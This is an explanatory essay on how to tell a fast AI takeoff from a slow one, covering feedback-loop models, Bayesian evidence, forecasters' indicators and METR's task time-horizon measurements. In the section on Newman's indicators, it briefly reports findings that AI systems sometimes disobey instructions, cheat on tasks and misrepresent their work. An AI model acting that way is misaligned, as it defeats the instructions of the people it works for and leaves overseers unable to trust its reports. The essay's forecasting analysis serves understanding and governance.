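# Signposts and leading indicators of fast and slow AI takeoff

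## What separates a fast takeoff from a slow one?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that helps people do research to AI far more capable than people. In the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that the first machine smarter than humans would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. The idea is now a practical concern. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that AI companies use their own best models to help build the next ones. The report describes an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Some of the participants with strong views expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI, while the others expected slower progress that levels off much earlier.

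A fast takeoff would last months to about two years, usually because automated AI research produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. A slow takeoff would spread over many years or decades, or level off, because bottlenecks limit progress. Older writing uses the same terms for different timespans. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, cited by the research group AI Impacts, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. A takeoff that people now call fast would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

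### Where the clock starts and stops

The length of a takeoff depends on where it starts and ends, and authors define these points differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The project's 2026 update defines an Automated Coder as AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superintelligence is AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that getting from the first to the second takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three years.

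Others measure takeoff from a later point. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, starts at the superhuman AI researcher, a system that can replace human researchers as well as coders. If AI automates coding in 2029 and all AI research in 2031, and superintelligence arrives in 2032, the AI Futures Project would record a three-year takeoff and METR a one-year takeoff.

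In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson looked instead at the breadth of what AI can do. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them, whether or not anyone had deployed these systems. He estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many people, himself included, had been calling this kind of takeoff "slow" when they meant only that it had no sudden jumps, even though it could still be very fast.

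Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the highest rate in the modern history of the world economy, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would feel extremely fast to anyone living through it. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the better one. He argued that somebody will therefore build slightly worse advanced AI first, and that this AI will already transform the economy.

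The weak step in the argument is the one from somebody building the technology to its effects showing up in economic output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this objection by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. If the AI-driven part starts tiny, it can grow for years without noticeably changing total output, and by the time it does, it is close to making up most of it. Output would then jump even though technological progress had been slow, and the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test.

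The opposite mismatch is also possible. AI could go from automated coding to superintelligence in a year inside a few data centres, and then spend several years waiting for factories, permits and robots. Output might double over four years before it first doubled in one. The AI Futures Project would call this a fast takeoff, but it would be slow by Christiano's test. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about takeoff speed while expecting the same future, so it helps to check which definition each is using before comparing their forecasts.

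### The feedback loop

Most arguments for a fast takeoff rest on one feedback loop. AI systems do AI research by writing code, running experiments and proposing new methods. This research produces better software, which here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. With better software, the same chips can run more copies of the AI, or smarter ones, and these do the next round of research.

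Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and the one after it is quicker still. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

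Eth and Davidson summarize this with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Their condition for acceleration is that *r* is greater than 1, assuming that AI does all of the research and the stock of hardware stays fixed.

Each doubling of software takes 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, so cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each software doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, which halves the time a given amount of effort takes. Each doubling thus takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

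For *r* = 0.7 that factor is 1.35, and for *r* = 1.4 it is 0.82. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes a month, a figure Eth and Davidson picked for illustration. The row for 0.7 is their own example, and the other two rows use the same formula.

| *r* | Successive doubling times, in days | Time to a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | about 300 days |
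| 1.0 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | about 150 days |
| 1.4 | 30, 25, 20, 17, 14 | about 106 days |

If the bottom row continued, the intervals would shrink so quickly that they would add up to less than six months, by which time the formula gives infinite progress. Physical limits would prevent that, but nobody knows how much progress they would allow.

Even the fizzle in the top row delivers a 32-fold improvement in under a year, which Eth and Davidson estimate, very roughly, is comparable to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together. It would also come when AI could already do all AI research. So *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, while the length of the first doubling determines how much happens before that difference matters. The three rows would also be hard to tell apart early on. The first doubling is identical in all three, and the second differs by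 only about two weeks between *r* = 0.7 and *r* = 1.4, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide.

Whether the real *r* exceeds 1 is disputed; Eth and Davidson guess that it is between 1 and 4, but are highly uncertain. The formula leaves out two practical obstacles. Experiments need computing power, which a growing number of AI researchers would have to share, and training each new model can take months. Eth and Davidson think both are surmountable, since better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. But when the AI Futures Project added the training run to its simulation in 2026, the simulated takeoff slowed somewhat. Dropping the assumption of fixed hardware favors a faster takeoff, because new chips can sustain progress after software improvements alone no longer can.

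### Four pictures of automated research

The loop describes what happens once AI does all the research. Toner and colleagues set out four models of how research might progress before then, after finding that workshop participants kept misunderstanding each other because they had different models in mind.

In the explosive version of the productivity-multiplier model, AI takes over an ever larger share of the research. Productivity starts at perhaps 20% above the human-only level and climbs to 10 times that level, then 100, then 1,000. Progress becomes so quick that tasks that were hard to automate at first are soon automated, and human involvement drops towards zero. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid takeoff, treats this version as plausible.

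The same multiplier can also fade if research yields too little for a given amount of computing power and other inputs. Automation spreads as before, but capabilities level off fairly early. Eth and Davidson consider this a serious possibility, corresponding to *r* below 1, and some of the AI Futures Project's simulated takeoffs stall this way until more computing power becomes available.

In a third model, based on Amdahl's law from computer science, speeding up some parts of a system helps less and less because the other parts limit its overall speed. AI might write all the code and run all the experiments but be unable to conceive new research programmes or operate data centres. Research would then advance at a manageable speed, with people closely involved. This model fits the view of sceptics who think some essential part of the work will stay slow however much the rest speeds up.

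In the expanding-pie model, each time AI takes over an activity, researchers discover that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make, so human work isn't a shrinking remainder. Toner and colleagues adapted their drawing of the model from Sayash Kapoor, and they cite *AI as Normal Technology*, his essay with Arvind Narayanan, as an example of the slow-progress view. Even so, they allow that research could move very rapidly in an expanding pie, although people would still be needed.

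All four models begin with AI doing a growing share of research, so a rise in that share fits every one of them and can't show which to expect. The models differ on whether capabilities then keep pace with automation, and on whether the tasks left to human researchers disappear, remain or are replaced by new ones.

### Leading and lagging indicators

An indicator is an observable quantity or event that should differ between takeoff scenarios. A leading indicator changes before the development it signals, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Benchmarks of AI's skill at research engineering are a leading indicator, because AI must be able to do a job before a company can hand it over. Staffing is a lagging indicator. A company might stop hiring junior research engineers once AI does their work, but Toner and colleagues warn that in a fast takeoff AI could sideline employees well before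 the hiring and firing figures changed.

Benchmarks give earlier warning than changes in staffing, but they are less reliable. Their tasks are tidier than real research, so a high score may not translate into faster progress, whereas a change in staffing reflects what a company actually does with its AI. Benchmarks are also scarce where they would be most useful. At the time of their report, Toner and colleagues knew of none for generating research ideas or setting research strategy, the skills that AI would need last before full automation.

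### Different deadlines for governance

How much warning is enough depends on the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a takeoff of about a year that leaves no time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation. Whether the AI is safe then depends on the company's leadership, its alignment team and whether ordinary employees object. Outsiders who want a say have to arrange it in advance, for instance by getting companies to commit to publishing safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a system is safe.

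*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and a co-author, makes the same point about institutions by imagining the past century running at ten times its actual speed. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The paper argues that some remedies, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow-moving institutions, are only feasible before an intelligence explosion begins. Eth and Davidson note a related problem with regulation tied to computing power, which would quickly become outdated if better software produced dangerous capabilities on the same chips. Regulators would then have to follow research inside the companies.

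A slow takeoff leaves time for ordinary politics, in which legislators pass a rule, see how it works and amend it. Governments may have some time to respond even if AI research is automated quickly. Toner and colleagues point out that AI trained to do AI research might need large amounts of new data, or long trial and error, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing.

Since nobody knows whether takeoff will be fast or slow, Toner and colleagues suggest measures that governments would be unlikely to regret either way: stronger defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, preparation for upheaval in the labour market, and break-glass plans for a sudden jump in capabilities. A break-glass plan needs an agreed trigger, which can't be a statistic that arrives a year late if the takeoff takes ten months.

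## When does an observation favour one scenario over the other?

A trigger for emergency plans is useful only if it would go off in a fast takeoff and probably wouldn't in a slow one. Many striking facts about AI fail this test. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which wasn't true even a year earlier. This is only weak evidence for a fast takeoff, because people who expect a slow one also expect AI companies to hand over as much coding as they can.

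### Measuring the strength of evidence

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of an observation if takeoff is fast, divided by its probability if takeoff is slow. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence at all, however dramatic it is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds of a fast takeoff after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

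Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance and counts everything else as slow, so the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. They then observe a signal that is 1.5 times as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 0.64, which is a probability of 39%. Two more independent signals of the same strength would raise the odds to 1.45, a probability of 59%.

Signals are independent in this sense if, within either scenario, seeing one doesn't make the others more likely. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the three signals are a jump in benchmark scores, a rise in the share of code that AI writes and a surge in revenue, all caused by one company releasing a much better model. Together they provide little more evidence than one signal would, so the answer stays near 39%.

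Signals this weak add up slowly, even when they are independent. Raising the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 90% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 21, or eight independent signals with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each. A single observation about twenty times as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one would have almost the same effect.

When an expected event fails to happen, that is also evidence, and sometimes stronger evidence than the event would have been. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay from November 2025, authors from both camps agreed that AI would probably saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years, meaning it would match or beat human experts on all the tasks in them. Suppose, for illustration, that the fast camp thought this 95% likely and the slow camp 80%. Someone who gave the fast scenario a 30% chance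 would move only to 34% if the benchmarks were saturated, but would drop to 10% if they weren't.

Events that both camps think unlikely can also be very informative. Both expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can do, would probably not have arrived. The *AI 2027* camp agreed "only barely", whereas Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect strong AGI any time soon. If those views meant a 45% chance and a 5% chance of strong AGI by then, its arrival would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and would take our person from 30% to 79%. The expectation about science already looks doubtful, because Chan and colleagues report that AI systems, working autonomously, have found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety research problem. It is hard to say how much that should change anyone's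 view, because neither camp published a probability for it.

### Why evidence may not settle the dispute in advance

The joint essay grew out of the CSET workshop, where some of its authors spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. If two camps make the same predictions for the next few years, what happens in those years will provide little evidence about which camp is right.

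More generally, Toner and colleagues concluded from the workshop that it would be hard to settle the dispute in advance with evidence, because each camp holds assumptions that let it treat contrary evidence as temporary. Their example of evidence for slow progress is that AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can call this a bottleneck and a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer and predict that performance will jump once the tools improve.

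Their other example is the growing share of research tasks that AI can automate. The fast camp sees this trend as the start of the feedback loop. The slow camp thinks these may simply be the easy tasks, which people can describe precisely and check with little effort. In that case, rapid automation only means that researchers reach the next obstacle sooner.

The same observation can fit both scenarios. In a debate on the Limitless Podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with Narayanan that progress was slow at the time, but said it was about as fast as he had predicted. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in research automation. A rising share of automated research might mean that progress is about to speed up, or it might be what the field now needs just to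 keep its current pace.

Toner and colleagues are right that no single observation of this kind will decide the matter, but explaining an observation away implies a prediction that can be tested. Anyone who blames poor computer use on the tools should expect quick improvement once better tools exist. If models still use computers poorly with better tools, that explanation fails. Likewise, anyone who says AI has automated only the easy part should expect automation to slow down when it reaches what Toner and colleagues call "messy" tasks, which have vague specifications, depend on a lot of context, involve other people or have no clear measure of success. If AI takes over those tasks just as quickly, people who expect a slow takeoff lose an important argument. These tests work only if people write down their predictions before the results come in.

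### What would embarrass each side

Narayanan expects slow progress because AI must learn many jobs inside real organizations, where data arrive slowly and mistakes can have serious consequences. He has been unusually willing to say what would count against this view, and he named several such observations in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. One was AI that learned from games or simulations and then coped with open-ended tasks. Another was an agent that could reliably handle a task like shopping or planning a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing" because he didn't think cost would remain a barrier for long.

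Cotra also asked him to imagine finding that staff at AI companies deferred to AI across very broad areas, with AI systems working at the level of team leads, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views. This is probably the best of the three tests for detecting a fast takeoff, because these changes could come before any effect on the wider economy, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

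Narayanan and Kapoor went further in the joint essay and accepted that the "normal technology" view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. That would be decisive evidence, but it would come far too late to serve as a warning.

Fast-takeoff forecasts can also turn out wrong, although they will take longer to test. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. That forecast wouldn't be clearly wrong until about 2035. There would be earlier evidence against it if AI did nearly all the research at a leading company but progress was no faster than before.

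Measurements of how much computing power experiments need could come even sooner. Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if research experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has established whether they must. Very small experiments already allow some extrapolation to large models, but they may miss what matters at the largest scale. AI companies could check how often results from small experiments hold up in large ones. A clear answer would be better evidence for one scenario over the other than another year of rising benchmark scores.

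Some evidence has already counted against the slow scenario. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a forecaster with long timelines looked back on a discussion from November 2023 and admitted having underestimated both AI's progress in mathematics and the leading companies' revenue.

### Newman's list, nearly two years on

Narayanan also suggested collecting many indicators and judging which worldview as a whole fits them best. Steve Newman, later a co-author of the CSET report, had tried something similar at the start of 2025 in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He described the slowest scenario he could make a good argument for, leaving out catastrophes and deliberate pauses, and the fastest he could take seriously. Then he looked for differences between them that the public could see.

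In Newman's slow scenario, AI gets better at neat, self-contained problems but struggles with tasks that take a person more than a few hours. Agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps) still disappoint people after 2030. AI only doubles the speed of researchers looking for new ideas, and in 2035 it matters about as much as the smartphone. In his fast scenario, AI generates its own training data and improves its own algorithms, and computing power makes up for shortages of data and talent. Even in this scenario, Newman didn't expect AI that could replace people in 95% of economic activity before the end of 2028.

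By his rule, a fast path should bring major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on "more or less all" of them in 2026. The table compares each indicator with the situation in late 2026.

| Newman's indicator | Late 2026 | Would it happen in his slow scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving in maths, science and code | Met | Mostly |
| The same methods work on questions without clear answers | Unsettled | No |
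| AI handles work that doesn't fit into a chat session | Partly met | Rarely |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | Not clearly met | No |
| Agents plan over many hours and are in wide use | Met inside AI companies | No |
| People give AI longer and longer tasks | Met inside AI companies | Only to a point |
| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | Unsettled | Unevenly |
| A larger model brings gains across the board | Unsettled | In a weaker form |
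| Data-centre spending grows geometrically | Met | Possibly not |
| At least one breakthrough arrives each year | Unsettled | No, one every few years |

The indicators for agents and long tasks distinguished the scenarios most clearly. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, and staff at leading companies delegate core research work to teams of AI systems. Newman's slow scenario did not allow for this by 2026. Better reasoning in maths and code distinguished the scenarios much less, because the slow scenario also included impressive results on well-defined problems. Spending is ambiguous because it reflects what investors and executives believe, and they could be wrong.

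The gaps in the table are mostly about messy work. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe an early trial for CRUX, a project that tests AI on real-world tasks. An agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, making two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. The task went well beyond a chat session, but this is only one trial. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in July, still ranks the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Reliability is also a problem. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

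The world has fallen short of the fast scenario by Newman's own rule, but that rule is very strict. If each of ten indicators independently had an 80% chance of appearing on a fast path, all ten would appear only about one time in nine, so missing a few is weak evidence against that path. The slow scenario has done worse, but it was the slowest that Newman could defend. Someone who expects a slow takeoff because ideas get harder to find, or because computing power runs short, can accept everything in the table, since that view doesn't require agents to be useless. Meeting about half the list is therefore strong evidence against Newman's slow scenario but only modest evidence against a slow takeoff in general.

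The breakthrough indicator could also miss a takeoff that began without anything people at the time would call a breakthrough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raised this problem in the comments. He thought there was about a 20% chance that by January 2027, perhaps just from scaling up existing methods, AI would take over most of a research engineer's job and make a company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. He asked whether even that would leave Newman unmoved, given how much weight the list put on new techniques.

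A sceptic replied that AI might at most double the speed of AI research, since experiments depend on computing power and on the judgement of senior researchers. Greenblatt answered that he meant how much work the staff could do, and that research as a whole might speed up much less. The sceptic accepted the distinction but still expected a factor of about two, and certainly not ten. Once they agreed on what they were measuring, a measurement could settle their disagreement. Greenblatt has since made a similar commitment, saying in a piece on an 80,000 Hours reading list that he would radically shorten his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made the company's employees four times as productive.

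### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator distinguishes fast takeoff from slow takeoff, appears early, is hard to game, can be measured repeatedly and keeps its meaning as AI improves. Few candidates do well on all five criteria.

An indicator can distinguish between the two scenarios only if it has an exact definition as well as a high likelihood ratio. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic has passed the halfway mark depends on what is counted. According to the company's published figures, AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, but in August AI completed only 26% of its research and development work with no more than high-level supervision.

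Early evidence is scarcest for research ideas and strategy, which lacked benchmarks when Toner and colleagues wrote. They suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from engineering to conducting experiments and then to ideas. That pace gives some indication of when AI might reach strategy, although the last step could be much harder.

Benchmarks are easy to repeat but also easy to game. Test questions leak into training data, developers optimize for high scores, and leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Scores can also be too low, because tests usually run on small budgets and short time limits. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, the CRUX project's conference paper, argues that scores can err in either direction. Real-world trials like the app test avoid some of these problems, but they rely on small samples and close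 reading, so they are harder to turn into a trend.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track quantities such as how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes on capital. Companies could record both every month. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.

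An otherwise sensible indicator can fail if its meaning changes over time. Newman once proposed tracking the percentage of live issues that AI, rather than people, solves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Cotra pointed out that as soon as AI can solve a certain kind of issue, people use it for every issue of that kind, so those still open are the ones it can't solve. AI could improve enormously while still appearing to fail at most of what remained. Measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person avoids this problem, provided that the person works without AI.

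## What does growth in the length of tasks AI can complete show?

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and the best models of late 2026 have reached roughly a working week. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that the chart of this growth helped start the campaign to slow down AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

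### How METR measures it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours.

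METR first paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow person. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timings.

METR then gave the same tasks to AI agents, each a model combined with software that lets it run commands and use tools. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

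The third step fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* and β are numbers chosen to fit each agent's record. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

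Suppose the fit gives an *h* of 2 hours and a β of 0.86. The agent's predicted success rate is then 80% at a task length of 24 minutes, its 80% time horizon, and 20% at 10 hours. A fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found gaps of four to six times.

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

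### What a time horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the agent can work, and agents usually finish several times faster. In a task that is long in METR's sense, the later steps depend on the earlier ones, as when fixing one bug reveals the next. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each.

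The length of a task is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI system. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at around a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times used for comparison come from people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that takes a contractor 16 hours might therefore take a maintainer one to three hours.

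Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, reported similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He also warned against treating the horizon as a measure of automation. An AI with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix.

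### The record so far

In early 2026, METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time depends on which tasks and years go into the trend.

| Task set | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days |

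The two middle rows cover much the same models, yet the doubling time in the second is a fifth shorter. METR attributes this mainly to the mix of tasks. On the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The 95% confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days.

Measured horizons then grew faster than even well-informed forecasters expected. In January 2026, when the longest was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early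 version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

### Why the scale ran out at 16 hours

METR labels measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, and almost none of those were left for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The other 26 lengths are estimates. With so few hard tasks, a single broken or wrongly timed task can shift the result by hours.

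Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. METR typically uses about four human attempts per task, so timing one month-long task would take about four months of work. While it lacked longer tasks, METR had to rely on other evidence. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but judged it roughly on trend. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

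On 20 November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones to the chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the skills that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

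### From 16 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, about 167 hours, as a milestone. New employees often become useful after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn how a company works, as they do. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings, or about 24 months at seven months per doubling and 14 months at four.

Counting from May 2026, the milestone would arrive in spring 2028 at the slower pace and in summer 2027 at the faster one. Uncertainty about the starting point shifts the date almost as much as the difference in pace. At the faster pace, a model would need 17 months if it really started at 8.5 hours and six months if it started at 55 hours. If the best models had already reached 40 hours by November, they were two doublings short of the milestone, or about seven months at the latest reported pace.

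These dates are extrapolations for software tasks. They don't predict when AI could replace a researcher for a month, and they are consistent with either a fast or a slow takeoff.

### Steady doubling fits both scenarios

Horizons can grow exponentially without help from automated research. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism. Suppose a task has many steps, the AI must get every step right, and it has the same small chance of error at each one. If the error rate is 1%, the AI has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles the number of steps to 138.

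Error rates tend to fall as a power law in the computing power used for training, and companies have increased that computing power exponentially. Together, these trends make the length of tasks AI can complete grow exponentially too. The growth so far is therefore consistent with a slow takeoff, and a steady doubling time is about as likely under a slow takeoff as under a fast one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

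A fast takeoff driven by automated research should shorten the doubling time, but by less than software progress speeds up, because automating research speeds up software much sooner than it speeds up the supply of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for about 46% of the growth in horizons and computing power for the rest. On that estimate, if AI doubled the speed of software progress while computing power grew as before, horizons would grow 1.46 times as fast, and a doubling time of 131 days would drop to 90.

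That change would be important but hard to recognize on the chart. METR's estimate of the doubling time drops from 131 to 89 days just from starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2023.

Another possible explanation for the faster pace since 2024, besides AI doing research, is that companies have put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the Time Horizon 1.1 release, credits this for growth of about ten times a year, up from about three times a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and can't keep growing faster than the rest. Doubling every 3.6 months is also growth of about ten times a year, so by November 2026 the pace had neither slowed nor increased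 further.

The absence of a large jump can be informative. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but they did not. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps despite several big training runs, which Greenblatt counted as evidence against the fastest forecasts.

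### Exponential or faster than exponential?

There is a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. An AI that could do any task people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the doublings would have to come closer together on the way to such an AI. Kwa accepts this argument but says there is little data on how sharply growth will accelerate.

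A slight acceleration in the trend is very hard to detect at first. Suppose one AI's task length starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, while another's starts at the same length and first doubles in four months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. After a year, the first would reach 128 hours and the second about 169. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, much wider than this gap. After 40 months, the first would reach 16,384 hours, or about eight working years, and the second would reach infinity.

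In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four kinds of curve to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts for the 50% horizon.

| Curve | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, with steadily accelerating growth | November 2027 | December 2029 |
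| Saturating, with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and the data barely changed the range of dates he had initially assumed. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably favour the exponential and a slightly faster power law, but Moss's results changed little when he added the older models.

METR defends its choice of an exponential by pointing out that it fitted the 2019–2025 results much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects a curve with a ceiling because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, which makes the height of the ceiling almost impossible to estimate. These are fair reasons to summarize past growth with an exponential, but they don't show whether growth will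 speed up or slow down from here.

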